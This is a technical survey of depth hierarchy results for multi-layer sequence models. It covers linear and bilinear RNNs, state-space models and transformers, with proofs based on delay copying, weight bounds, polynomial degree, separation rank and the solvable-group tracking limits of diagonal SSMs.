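# Depth hierarchies in multi-layer sequence models: when an added layer lets a model compute more

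## Layers, recurrence and what a depth hierarchy claims

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in a string of tokens (words, letters, bits) and produces an output at each position. Most such models consist of stacked layers. The first layer works on the tokens, and each later layer works on the outputs of the one before it. The number of layers is the model's depth, and developers have tended to increase it. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had 48 layers in 2019, and GPT-3 had 96 a year later (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025, *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*).

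Researchers who study depth hierarchies ask whether a deeper model can solve some task that no shallower model of the same kind can solve, whatever its weights. This question is narrower than whether deeper models work better. The answer depends on the kind of model and, more than one might expect, on what stays fixed as the number of layers grows.

### Along time and up the stack

A recurrent neural network (RNN) keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at every token. In a stack, each layer has a state of its own. Let $h_t^{(l)}$ stand for the state of layer $l$ after token $t$, and let $h_t^{(0)} = x_t$ be the token itself, written as a vector. The update, in the form that Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, use, is

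$$h_t^{(l)} = \sigma\left(V^{(l)} h_{t-1}^{(l)} + U^{(l)} h_t^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right).$$

The matrix $V$ applies to the layer's own previous state, $U$ applies to the current output of the layer below, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and acts on each coordinate separately; common choices are tanh and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The width, written $n$ or $d$, is the length of the state vector.

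One can picture the computation as a grid, with time running to the right and layers running upward. Each cell receives one arrow from the left and one from below. In the nonlinear RNN both arrows pass through $\sigma$, so a number that enters with the first of a thousand tokens has gone through a thousand nonlinear steps by the end, even in a single layer. (Depth here never counts those time steps, only layers.)

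Remove $\sigma$ and the result is a linear RNN, whose every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. There is also a middle course, which keeps the nonlinearity on the upward arrows only:

$$h_t^{(l)} = V^{(l)} h_{t-1}^{(l)} + U^{(l)} \sigma\left(h_t^{(l-1)}\right) + b^{(l)}.$$

In models of this type, a number passes through roughly one nonlinearity per layer, however long the input is. Depth is therefore much scarcer than in the older RNNs, which is why so much of the theory concerns these models.

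State-space models (SSMs) belong to it. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, define an SSM layer by

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t), \qquad y_t = \mathrm{dec}(h_t, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input, $A(x_t)$ is a matrix, $b(x_t)$ is a vector and dec is a readout, normally a nonlinear one, whose result $y_t$ goes to the next layer. In S4, an early and influential SSM, $A$ is the same matrix at every step. In Mamba, a later design for language, $A$ changes with the token and is diagonal, so each coordinate of the state has its own multiplying factor, which lies between 0 and 1.

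In both cases the update is affine in the old state once the input is known: multiply, then add. Designers accept this restriction for the sake of speed. Two affine updates in a row make another affine update,

$$A_2(A_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2A_1)\,h + (A_2b_1 + b_2),$$

so a computer can merge the updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and finish $T$ tokens in about $\log T$ rounds. A nonlinear RNN has to go through them one at a time. The same formula shows what the model gives up. Any block of tokens, however long, acts on a layer's state as one affine map, and the layer's own state has no say in which map that is.

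A transformer carries no state along at all. In causal attention, each position $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, and every position $j$ up to and including $i$ supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The output at position $i$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}},$$

a weighted average of the values so far, in which the best-matching keys weigh most. A small feedforward network then transforms the result at each position. Within one layer, position 5 cannot use what position 4 has just worked out in that same layer; it has to wait for the layer above. All step-by-step work therefore runs up the stack.

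| Model | Along time, within a layer | Up the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear RNN | nonlinear step at every token | nonlinear |
| Linear RNN | affine step at every token | affine |
| SSM | affine step; the factor is constant (S4) or changes with the token (Mamba) | nonlinear |
| Transformer | one weighted average over the positions so far | nonlinear |

### Four small tasks

Most of the proofs and many of the experiments use a few toy problems, because proving a theorem requires a task whose exact difficulty is known.

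The parity task is to report, after each bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the answers are odd, odd, even, odd. This takes only one bit of memory. A single SSM layer can do it if the factor that multiplies its state can be negative. The layer multiplies the state by −1 on every 1 and by +1 on every 0, and the sign of the state gives the answer. Mamba and S4 cannot use this method, because Mamba's factors cannot flip the sign and S4 applies the same factor to both tokens.

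In delayed copying, the model outputs the input from $p$ steps earlier, or zero if there was no such input. With $p = 2$, the input 7, 3, 9, 4 gives 0, 0, 7, 3. The only difficulty is storage, since the model has to hold the last $p$ inputs until it outputs them.

Permutation tracking is the problem of keeping track of items, such as cups, as they are shuffled. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate it with a short program that sets x, y, z to 0, 1, 2, then swaps x with y, y with z, and x with y again. The values go from (0, 1, 2) to (1, 0, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), so x ends as 2. Unlike in parity, order matters. Swapping x with y and then y with z gives (1, 2, 0), while the opposite order gives (2, 0, 1). This is difficult for a diagonal SSM because multiplying by numbers gives the same product in any order, and group theory gives exact limits on what such a model can do. An SSM with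 a full matrix $A(x_t)$ does not have this difficulty. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports that a linear SSM with an input-dependent matrix learned to compose permutations with one layer, as an RNN does.

In the function composition task, a model receives a starting value and the lookup tables of several functions, and must output the result of applying the functions in order. Suppose the values are the numbers 1 to 3 and the starting value is 2. Let the first table be 3, 1, 2 (so 1 goes to 3, 2 goes to 1, and 3 goes to 2) and the second 3, 2, 2. The first function sends 2 to 1, the second sends 1 to 3, and the answer is 3. The model receives the input as one stream: 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2, 2. An ordinary program could read the stream once while storing little more than the current value and its position in the table. But it would have to compare the two, and an SSM layer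 cannot use its state to choose how to process the next token. It can only pass the state to a higher layer, which must make the comparison.

### Separation and hierarchy

For a fixed kind of model and fixed limits on its size, let $\mathcal{C}(L)$ be the set of functions that models with $L$ layers can compute within those limits. A depth separation is a function that lies in $\mathcal{C}(L')$ for some $L' > L$ but not in $\mathcal{C}(L)$. A strict depth hierarchy has a separation for every $L$, so adding enough layers always makes some new function computable. A single separation doesn't establish a hierarchy, because two layers could compute more than one while the third and all later layers added nothing.

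To prove a separation, one constructs a deeper model, including its weights, that solves a task, then proves that the shallower model can't solve it. The second step is harder because it has to rule out every possible setting of the shallower model's weights. A separation doesn't establish that the deeper model can learn the task, since gradient descent may never find the weights that solve it.

The pattern comes from feedforward networks, which have layers but no time direction. Adding layers to these networks lets them compute more only because of the nonlinearity between layers. Without it, if layer one computes $W_1x$ and layer two multiplies the result by $W_2$, the pair computes $(W_2W_1)x$, which a single layer with the matrix $W_2W_1$ can also compute. The same holds for any number of linear layers. A stack of linear recurrent layers also computes only linear functions of the input,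 but each layer has a state that carries information to later steps. Lizaire and colleagues proved that every added layer of the same width (two or more) strictly enlarges the set of functions the stack can compute.

With a nonlinearity, depth in a feedforward network can replace an exponential amount of width. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Two ReLU layers can compute it. Composing the tent with itself turns each slope into a new tent, so $k$ copies in a row give a sawtooth with $2^k$ straight pieces. Composing two piecewise-linear functions can multiply their numbers of pieces, while adding them gives at most the sum, and a shallow network mostly adds. For $k = 43$, a deep network with 172 neurons classifies all of Telgarsky's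 test points correctly, while a two-layer network with half a million neurons in each layer gets at least a sixth of them wrong.

Telgarsky's deep network grows with the problem, but Eldan and Shamir (2015) showed in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that a single extra layer can make an exponential difference. They found a function of $d$ inputs, depending roughly only on the distance from the origin, that a three-layer network of polynomial width expresses and that no two-layer network approximates beyond a constant error unless its width is exponential in $d$. For a decade nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had three layers or more. In August 2026, Safran (2026) proved such a gap in *Every Layer Counts* for ReLU networks at every pair of neighbouring depths. He showed that $k+1$ layers of width about $d^4$ compute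 a function that $k$ layers cannot approximate without exponential width. The construction places all the inputs at an exponentially large distance from the origin. It is still open whether a hierarchy this strong holds for inputs of ordinary size, and under the usual regularity conditions a proof would also settle old problems about Boolean circuits.

### What the comparison holds fixed

Whether a deeper network can compute more than a shallow one depends on how their size is measured. Lizaire and colleagues compared linear RNNs using three measures. At equal width, the deeper network can compute strictly more. With the same total number of hidden units, the shallow network can compute more, because one state of $nL$ numbers is more flexible than $L$ separate states of $n$ numbers. With the same number of parameters, the deeper network has the advantage for some functions, including delayed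 copying, because one wide layer needs more parameters than several narrow layers with the same total number of units. By their formula, four layers of width 8 with a single input channel take 488 parameters, while one layer with the same 32 units takes 1,088.

That last result depends on the type of state matrix. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Depth on the Expressivity of Deep Linear State-Space Models*, studied linear SSMs with diagonal matrices, for which extra width adds little computation, and found depth and width roughly interchangeable. A model with $l$ layers of width $m$ can do everything that one layer of width $l(m-1)+1$ can do, and one layer of width $lm$ can do everything that the $l$-layer model can. Depth does matter when the size of the weights is capped. A single layer with weights up to $c$ has an equivalent with $l$ layers and weights no larger than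 $2c^{2/(l+1)}$. For $c = 1000$ and five layers, that means weights of at most 20.

Limiting a network's weights can also remove the advantage of depth. Telgarsky's sawtooth is made by composing a tent function with itself, and its teeth depend on the tent having exactly full height. According to *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), depth loses its advantage on this function if one measures a network by a norm of its weights instead of counting neurons. That norm requires shrinking the tent to a sixth of its height or less, and composing the shrunken tent with itself yields only a smaller tent.

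Precision, the number of bits $p$ for each stored number, matters even more for recurrent models. If it were unlimited, a model could code two tokens as 1 and 2 and update a one-number state by $h_t = h_{t-1}/3 + x_t$. The base-3 digits of that number would then record the whole input, and a powerful enough readout could compute anything from it in one layer, so there would be no depth hierarchy. Shakerinava and colleagues allow arbitrary functions for $A$, $b$ and the readout, so the limits in their theorems depend on finite precision. If a transformer rounds every number, its attention weights all become zero beyond some length, so Yang and colleagues round everything except the sums inside attention. The product of width and precision can't simply be treated as "memory" either. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* that,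 in the plain SSM, $w$ numbers of $p$ bits cannot in general replace one number of $wp$ bits, or the other way round.

Depth hierarchy theorems differ in whether the weights may change with input length. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) allows them to change. It proves that, for any constant $L$, an $L$-layer transformer needs a width that grows as a power of the input length to compose $L$ functions, and that the task is exponentially easier with $L+1$ layers. Yang and colleagues proved a hierarchy that they call parameter-uniform, in which one set of weights must work for all lengths. Their result bears more directly on length generalization, since a trained model uses the same weights on inputs longer than any in its training data.

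Theorems also differ in their assumptions. Before the 2024 result, lower bounds for multi-layer transformers depended on unproved conjectures about computation. These bounds include a separation by Sanford and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues list as conditional. An unconditional theorem holds even if such conjectures turn out to be false.

The two depths need not be consecutive. Zubić and colleagues proved that an SSM with $L$ layers and width $d$ can compose $L+3$ functions on $N$ values only if $d^2p$ is at least of order $N/L^3$. With $L+4$ layers, one number of about $\log N$ bits is enough. Computational power therefore keeps growing with depth, but the theorem does not show which of the four added layers brings the gain.

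All this helps with an apparent contradiction. Wang and Xue (2023), in *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory*, proved that five SSM layers can approximate any bounded, continuous map from input sequences to output sequences, provided that no output depends on later inputs. If five layers can do everything, a sixth looks useless. Their proof uses a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, by which any continuous function of $T$ variables has the form

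$$f(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{q=0}^{2T} \Phi\left(\sum_{p=1}^{T} b_p\,\phi(x_p + qa) + c_q\right).$$

Two layers approximate the inner function $\phi$, one layer adds up over time, and two more approximate the outer function $\Phi$. But the outer sum has $2T+1$ terms, so the number of neurons grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. A hierarchy theorem that caps the width, or requires one set of weights for all lengths, rules out this growth. Similarly, a two-layer feedforward network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, and Eldan and Shamir's theorem concerns how wide it must be.

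Wang and Xue also give a construction whose size does not depend explicitly on $T$, for maps that treat every time step alike. It expands the map into a series of products of past inputs, much like a Taylor series, and truncates the series at some order. The size can still depend on $T$ through the order required, as parity shows. With bits coded as +1 and −1, the parity of $T$ bits is the product of all $T$ of them, which is a term of order $T$, and no lower-order expansion approximates it well.

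## Proofs that count memory and multiplications in recurrent networks

Lizaire and colleagues proved their depth hierarchy for linear RNNs by counting storage cells. Since the outputs stay linear at every depth, an extra layer can only add new weighted sums of the inputs.

Let $\mathcal{H}(n,L)$ be the set of functions that linear RNNs with $L$ layers of width $n$ compute, from input sequences of any length to sequences of top-layer states. The theorem is

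$$\mathcal{H}(n,L) \subsetneq \mathcal{H}(n,L+1) \qquad \text{for every } n \ge 2 \text{ and } L \ge 1.$$

A network with $L+1$ layers can compute everything a network with $L$ layers can, because an added top layer with $U$ equal to the identity matrix and $V$ and $b$ equal to zero copies the layer below. Proving that the extra layer lets the network compute more requires a function that $L+1$ layers compute and $L$ layers do not. Copying with a delay of $p$ steps is one such function.

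### A delay line made of layers

The construction treats each layer as a short queue. With width 4 and three layers, the states after token $t$ are

$$\begin{aligned} h_t^{(1)} &= (x_{t-3},\,x_{t-2},\,x_{t-1},\,x_t)\\ h_t^{(2)} &= (x_{t-6},\,x_{t-5},\,x_{t-4},\,x_{t-3})\\ h_t^{(3)} &= (x_{t-9},\,x_{t-8},\,x_{t-7},\,x_{t-6}). \end{aligned}$$

At every step, the matrix $V$ shifts a layer's queue by one place and drops the oldest entry. The matrix $U$ fills the free place with the oldest entry of the layer below. Neighbouring layers therefore share one input ($x_{t-3}$ is in both the first and the second), so each layer adds only $n-1$ steps of delay. The oldest entry in the top layer is $x_{t-9}$, and in general $L$ layers reach a delay of $L(n-1)$.

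To show that no network does better, Lizaire and colleagues follow each input through the grid of layers and time steps. The whole network has $nL$ cells. At any time $t$, the $p$ inputs before the current one must all pass from the previous step to this one, because the network has yet to output them. They take up $p$ cells. Each input must also climb once into every layer, and since one new input arrives per step, there are in the long run $L$ climbs per step, which need $L$ more cells. So $nL \ge p + L$. Over a run of $K$ steps the exact inequality is

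$$KnL \ge Kp + (K-p)L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \le L(n-1) + \frac{pL}{K},$$

and for large $K$ the last term falls below one, which leaves $p \le L(n-1)$. A delay of $(L+1)(n-1)$ is then impossible with $L$ layers and just possible with $L+1$.

A weakness of this argument is its assumption that each stored input sits in its own cell. The paper's justification, given in a footnote, is that spreading an input over several cells would waste space. But a linear network can also store linear combinations of inputs, such as $x_1+x_2$ in one cell and $x_1-x_2$ in another.

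Some algebra gives the same bound without the assumption. If $q$ stands for a delay of one step, then a delay of $p$ steps is $q^p$, and layer $l$ multiplies its input by $(I - V^{(l)}q)^{-1}U^{(l)}$. The entries of that inverse are polynomials in $q$ of degree at most $n-1$, divided by the determinant of $I - V^{(l)}q$, which equals 1 at $q=0$. All $L$ layers and a linear readout together give a quotient $P(q)/D(q)$, in which $P$ has degree at most $L(n-1)$ and $D(0)=1$. If the quotient equals $q^p$, then $P = q^pD$ has degree at least $p$, so $p \le L(n-1)$.

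The bound holds because the network is linear. Lizaire and colleagues expect the same memory gain in networks with nonlinear activations. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover those networks, because a high-precision nonlinear layer could store two inputs in one cell.

### The price of a layer

When a shallow and a deep network have the same total number of cells, the shallow one has the advantage. Formally, the comparison is between a stack of $L$ layers, whose states together form one vector of $nL$ numbers, and a single layer of width $nL$. The single layer can always imitate the stack, because substituting each layer's equation into the one above gives one large linear recurrence. The state matrix of that recurrence has zeros above its diagonal blocks, whereas a single layer can also have nonzero entries there.

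A wide single layer can also do things the stack cannot. After the first token, and with no constants, the state of the stack's second layer is $U^{(2)}U^{(1)}x_1$. If $U^{(1)}$ has rank one, it keeps only one combination of the input's coordinates, so the second layer receives only that combination. A wide single layer can write one combination into its first block of cells and two into its second.

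The same holds for delays. One layer with 12 cells reaches a delay of 11, two layers of 6 reach 10, and three layers of 4 reach 9. Each boundary between layers wastes one cell, because the layers on either side hold the same input.

An equal number of parameters can favour depth again. With one input channel, the matrices $V$ have $Ln^2$ entries, the matrices $U$ have $(L-1)n^2+n$, and the constants add $Ln$, for a total of

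$$(2L-1)n^2 + (L+1)n.$$

The number of parameters grows quadratically with width but only linearly with depth. Lizaire and colleagues proved that for every depth $L$ and every width $n \ge 4$, some function in $\mathcal{H}(n,L)$ requires more parameters in any shallower linear RNN. The function is again a delay, set at $L(n-1)$ in the full proof in the appendix. The proof sketch in the main text gives $(L+1)(n-1)$, which must be a mistake, because by the bound above the $L$-layer network could not produce that delay.

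The table gives the smallest width that reaches a given delay, and the number of parameters that follows from the formula.

| Delay | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | width 10: 120 | width 6: 126 | width 4: 96 |
| 10 | width 11: 143 | width 6: 126 | width 5: 145 |
| 12 | width 13: 195 | width 7: 168 | width 5: 145 |

For a delay of 9, three layers clearly need the fewest resources, but two layers need more than one layer does. For a delay of 10, three layers need the most. This is a rounding effect, because widths are whole numbers and two layers of width 6 can hold a delay of 10 anyway. The theorem therefore guarantees that the deeper network needs fewer resources at one well-chosen delay for each network shape, not at every delay.

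The condition $n \ge 4$ has a similar origin. Two layers of width 3 reach a delay of 4 with 36 parameters, and a single layer of width 5 does it with 35. At width 4 the delay is 6 and the two-layer network wins, 60 to 63. (The exact crossing point is $(3+\sqrt{13})/2$, about 3.3.)

The rounding hardly matters for long delays. A single layer needs $p^2+4p+3$ parameters for a delay of $p$, while a stack of $p$ layers of width 2 needs $10p-2$. At $p=100$, the single layer needs 10,403 parameters and the stack needs 998.

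However, this count includes every entry of every matrix, and most entries in the delay line are zero. A model with the shift pattern built in would need far fewer numbers, so a single wide layer would no longer look inefficient. The advantage of adding layers therefore applies to dense matrices, which most SSMs avoid.

### Depth in place of large weights

With diagonal state matrices, depth and width are roughly interchangeable in linear SSMs, as Bao and colleagues found, until someone limits the size of the weights. The reason lies in the kernel $\rho(t)$, the weight that the output gives to the input from $t$ steps ago. For a single diagonal layer of width $m$,

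$$\rho(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i b_i \alpha_i^t,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the factor that multiplies coordinate $i$ at each step, $b_i$ is its input weight and $c_i$ its output weight.

Take two layers of width one, with factors 0.90 and 0.89 and all other weights equal to 1. An input can spend some of its $t$ steps in the first layer and the rest in the second, and the sum over all the ways to divide them is

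$$\sum_{s=0}^{t} 0.90^s\, 0.89^{\,t-s} = \frac{0.90^{t+1} - 0.89^{t+1}}{0.90 - 0.89} = 90 \cdot 0.90^t - 89 \cdot 0.89^t.$$

A single layer of width two can also compute this, but the product $b_1c_1$ must be 90, so at least one of its weights must be about 9.5 or more. These weights grow without limit as the two factors move closer together. When the factors are equal, the kernel becomes $(t+1)\alpha^t$, which a single diagonal layer can approximate but never match, so depth and width are then equivalent only in the limit.

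The general bound comes from counting the weights along a signal's path. In an $l$-layer model, a signal passes through $l+1$ weights: one on entry, one between each pair of neighbouring layers, and one at the exit. In a single layer it passes through two. If the single layer's weights go up to $c$, a coefficient can be as large as $c^2$, and the deeper model can produce the same coefficient as a product of $l+1$ weights of about $c^{2/(l+1)}$ each. The construction of Bao and colleagues increases the bound on each weight by another factor of 2, so for two layers the guaranteed bound is smaller than $c$ only if $c$ is above 8.

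They also turned the bound around. To bring weights of up to $c_1>1$ below a cap $c_2>2$, at roughly the same total width, one never needs more than

$$\left\lceil \frac{2\ln c_1}{\ln (c_2/2)} - 1 \right\rceil$$

layers. For $c_1=1000$ and a cap of 4, this gives 19.

These are upper bounds on what a deep model needs. They separate one layer from many because a sum of distinct exponentials has only one set of coefficients, and a single layer of that width cannot avoid the large ones. The theorems do not rule out that the shallower of two multi-layer models could use equally small weights. They therefore prove a depth separation under a weight limit, but not yet a strict hierarchy.

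The width bound, by contrast, is exact. Three layers of width 4 can reproduce every single-layer model of width 10, but Bao and colleagues constructed a single-layer model of width 11 that three layers of width 4 cannot reproduce.

Delays are hard for all these models. A delay of $p$ steps is $q^p$, which grows without bound as $q$ grows, while each coordinate of a diagonal layer contributes $1/(1-\alpha q)$, which stays bounded. A diagonal linear SSM can therefore only approximate a delay, at any depth. Bao and colleagues trained such models to reproduce a delay, holding the effective width $l(m-1)+1$ fixed, and the error fell as they went from one layer to five. As depth increased, each pass through the data took longer, and the equivalent single layer would have needed larger weights. These results fit the theory, though it covers only the linear case.

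### Multiplying inputs together

Everything so far concerns storage. Depth has a second use in networks that multiply their inputs. In a second-order RNN, the update contains products of the layer's own state with the input from below. If one keeps only those products, coordinate $k$ of layer $l$ follows

$$h_{t,k}^{(l)} = \sum_{i,j} \mathcal{A}^{(l)}_{ijk}\, h_{t-1,i}^{(l)}\, h_{t,j}^{(l-1)},$$

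where $\mathcal{A}^{(l)}$ is a three-way array of weights. Lizaire and colleagues call this a bilinear RNN. It has no activation function, but its outputs are polynomials in the inputs. One layer of width one with the update $h_t = h_{t-1}x_t$ simply keeps a running product of its inputs.

Suppose we stack such one-number layers, start every state at 1, and feed in two numbers, $a$ and then $b$. After the first step, every layer holds $a$. At the second step, layer 1 multiplies its $a$ by $b$ and gets $ab$. Layer 2 multiplies its own $a$ by $ab$ and gets $a^2b$, and layer 3 does the same with $a^2b$ and gets $a^3b$. Each added layer raises the power of $a$ by one.

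A wider network can add up more such products but cannot put more factors into any of them. After the first step, every state in every layer is linear in the first input. At the second step, each term collects at most one of those states per layer. With $L$ layers the output therefore has degree at most $L$ in the first input, whatever the width, while $L+1$ layers can compute $a^{L+1}b$. That is the proof of a strict depth hierarchy for bilinear RNNs, and here, unlike in linear RNNs, no amount of width makes up for a missing layer. (To show that the deeper network loses nothing, the proof adds a skip connection around the new layer, since a purely bilinear layer has no simple way to copy. Second-order RNNs that also keep the ordinary linear terms don't need it.)

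The paper also describes the degree as growing exponentially with depth. That refers to a different quantity, the total degree in all $T$ inputs together, for which it proves an upper bound of $T^L$. The bound is loose. A layer's degree at step $t$ is at most its own degree at step $t-1$ plus that of the layer below at step $t$, and adding these up over the grid gives a maximum of

$$\binom{T+L-1}{L}.$$

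The one-number layers above attain this total degree. For ten inputs and three layers it is 220, while the bound allows 1,000. For two inputs it is $L+1$. The total degree grows only polynomially in depth when the sequence length is fixed, but exponentially when length and depth increase together. The hierarchy proof uses only the count for two inputs, so the gap between the total degree and the bound does not affect it.

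Full bilinear layers need many parameters, because $\mathcal{A}$ has $n^3$ entries. One can instead build $\mathcal{A}$ as a sum of $R$ terms, each a product of three vectors, where $R$ is the rank. At width 64, a rank of 64 cuts 262,144 numbers per layer to 12,288. Lizaire and colleagues showed that adding a layer enlarges the class of functions as long as the rank doesn't fall. They also showed that raising the rank from $R$ to $R+1$ enlarges the class at every depth, provided that $R<n$. This second result holds because the first input has to pass through $R$ channels in each layer, so the states it can produce fill at most $R$ dimensions, and extra layers cannot raise that limit.

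They suggest that these results may help explain gated networks and Mamba, which also multiply states by functions of the input. Another of their theorems shows that nonlinear functions between layers cannot, in general, replace such products at any fixed depth.

The degree argument needs inputs that range over real numbers, which limits how it applies to language. Tokens are usually coded as one-hot vectors, whose entries are all 0 or 1. For such inputs, $a^{L+1}b$ equals $ab$, which one layer can compute.

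### Dependence between the two halves of a sequence

An older argument does work for finite alphabets. Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2017), in *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks*, asked how strongly a network's output can depend on the first half of a sequence and the second half jointly. Their measure, the Start-End separation rank, is the smallest $K$ for which one can write the output as

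$$y(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x_1,\dots,x_{T/2})\; g'_k(x_{T/2+1},\dots,x_T).$$

With a finite alphabet, the outputs form a matrix with a row for every possible first half of the input and a column for every possible second half. $K$ is the rank of this matrix. For example, if the output is 1 when the two halves are identical and 0 otherwise, the matrix is the identity, and its rank for six-bit inputs is 8.

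This measure has little to do with storage. A delay of more than $T/2$ steps has rank 1, because the output at time $T$ depends only on the first half of the inputs. Any weighted sum of the inputs has rank at most 2, with one term for each half. The measure therefore does not capture any part of the hierarchy of linear RNNs.

Levine and colleagues applied it to what they call recurrent arithmetic circuits, which multiply where an ordinary RNN adds:

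$$h_t = (W^{H} h_{t-1}) \odot (W^{I} f(x_t)).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $f$ turns each token into a vector of $M$ features. For plain token codes, $M$ is the size of the alphabet. A layer's width is its number of channels, $R$.

With one layer, the first half of the sequence affects the output only through the $R$ numbers in the state at time $T/2$. For any given second half, the output is a linear function of those numbers. The rank is therefore at most $R$ for any sequence length, and for almost all weights it equals the smaller of $R$ and $M^{T/2}$.

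A second layer changes this because it uses the first layer's state again at every step. During the second half it multiplies by a combination of the same $R$ numbers $T/2$ times over, so the output contains products of $T/2$ of them. The number of different products of that kind is a multiset coefficient, which counts selections with repetition:

$$\left(\!\!\binom{R}{T/2}\!\!\right) = \binom{R+T/2-1}{T/2}.$$

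Levine and colleagues proved that for almost all weights the rank of a two-layer circuit is at least this large, with the smaller of $M$ and $R$ in place of $R$. They needed to find only one choice of weights that reaches the bound, because the relevant determinant is a polynomial in the weights, and a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere.

With ten symbols, ten channels and sequences of length 20, one layer has rank 10 and two layers have rank at least 92,378. A single layer would need at least that many channels to compute the same function, and about ten million at length 40. The proofs by delay and by degree each give one function that a shallower network cannot compute. This proof shows that, for almost every two-layer circuit, no single layer of reasonable width can compute the same function.

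For more than two layers there is only a conjecture, that the rank is at least

$$\min\left\{ \left(\!\!\binom{\min\{M,R\}}{\left(\!\binom{T/2}{L-1}\!\right)}\!\!\right),\; M^{T/2} \right\}.$$

The double brackets again denote multiset coefficients. The paper's example with $T=6$ and $L=3$ takes "3 over 2" to be 6, where an ordinary binomial coefficient would be 3. In the example with ten symbols and length 20, the conjecture would give three layers a rank of $10^{10}$, the largest possible for sequences of that kind. Counting products as before, but now including the second layer's own state, shows that two layers can reach a rank of at most 923,780, which is $R$ times the proved lower bound. A proof of the conjecture would therefore separate three layers from two in this case.

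*Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ziv, 2019) restated the conjecture without proving it, and no proof seems to have followed. The hierarchy itself is established for real-valued inputs. Arithmetic circuits are a special case of the rank-limited bilinear networks of Lizaire and colleagues, and the example used to separate depths in those networks is itself an arithmetic circuit, so the degree argument covers arithmetic circuits at every depth. It is still unknown how fast the dependence between the two halves can grow with each layer, and a result on that growth would also apply to tokens.

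## Proofs from group theory for diagonal state-space models

For token inputs, group theory gives a depth hierarchy for diagonal SSMs such as Mamba, with an exact number of layers for each task. It applies to tasks like the cup shuffle.

### How a group comes apart

Three cups, labelled 0, 1 and 2, stand in a row. The move $s$ swaps the first two cups, and the move $r$ puts the first cup at the end. From 0 1 2, $s$ gives 1 0 2 and $r$ gives 1 2 0. We write moves in the order we make them, so $sr$ means $s$ first and then $r$. The combinations $e$ (do nothing), $r$, $r^2$, $s$, $sr$ and $sr^2$ produce all six arrangements.

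These six elements form the group $S_3$. A group is a set with an associative way of combining any two elements into a third, an identity $e$ that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. A group is Abelian if the order of combination never matters, as in addition. $S_3$ is not Abelian, since $sr$ leads to 0 2 1 and $rs$ to 2 1 0. Instead, $sr = r^2s$, which means that moving a shift past a swap reverses the shift's direction.

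The shifts $e$, $r$ and $r^2$ form a smaller group inside $S_3$, called $C_3$. This subgroup is normal, which means that $gng^{-1}$ is a shift for every shift $n$ and every element $g$ of $S_3$. The elements $e$ and $s$ also form a subgroup, but it is not normal, because $rsr^{-1} = sr$ is not in it.

A normal subgroup $N$ divides the larger group $G$ into classes called cosets, where two elements are in the same coset if they differ only by a member of $N$. The cosets combine consistently, so they form a group of their own, the quotient $G/N$, which is a coarser version of $G$. In $S_3$, the three shifts form one coset and the three elements that involve a swap form the other, and the two combine like even and odd numbers under addition. So $S_3$ is built from two Abelian groups, the quotient $C_2$, which counts swaps modulo 2, and the normal subgroup $C_3$, which counts shifts modulo 3.

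For larger groups, we look for a chain of subgroups that shrinks from $G_k = G$ to $G_0 = \{e\}$ in $k$ steps, with each subgroup normal in the one before it ($G_{i+1} \trianglerighteq G_i$). Such a chain is called a subnormal series of length $k$, and the quotients $G_{i+1}/G_i$ are its factors. A group is solvable if it has a series whose factors are all Abelian, and the length of the shortest such series is its derived length. A quotient $G/N$ is Abelian exactly when $N$ contains every commutator $aba^{-1}b^{-1}$ of elements of $G$, so we can find a shortest series by starting with $G$ and repeatedly taking the subgroup generated by the commutators.

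### The theorem and some first cases

A model tracks a group if it outputs the product $g_1g_2\cdots g_t$ after each token $g_t$. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that a $k$-layer diagonal SSM can track a group at finite precision if and only if the group has a subnormal series of length $k$ with Abelian factors. In this result, the factors that multiply the SSM's state may be complex and may depend on the token.

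In their model, every layer receives the original token and the states of all layers below it. The functions $A$ and $b$ and the readout are arbitrary, and the width and number of bits can be any size as long as they do not grow with the input length.

| Group | What it describes | Shortest chain | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_6$ | addition modulo 6 | $C_6 \trianglerighteq \{e\}$ | 1 |
| $S_3$ | shuffles of three cups | $S_3 \trianglerighteq C_3 \trianglerighteq \{e\}$ | 2 |
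| $A_4$ | shuffles of four cups with an even number of swaps | $A_4 \trianglerighteq V \trianglerighteq \{e\}$ | 2 |
| $S_4$ | shuffles of four cups | $S_4 \trianglerighteq A_4 \trianglerighteq V \trianglerighteq \{e\}$ | 3 |
| $A_5$ | shuffles of five cups with an even number of swaps | none | no number suffices |

Here $V$ consists of the identity and the three double swaps, such as the one that turns 0 1 2 3 into 1 0 3 2. In $A_5$ the commutators generate the whole group, so taking commutators never produces a smaller group. A model that tracked every shuffle of five cups would also track $A_5$, so no diagonal SSM of any depth can track all those shuffles. This result is unconditional, whereas the earlier argument for it relied on a conjecture about Boolean circuits.

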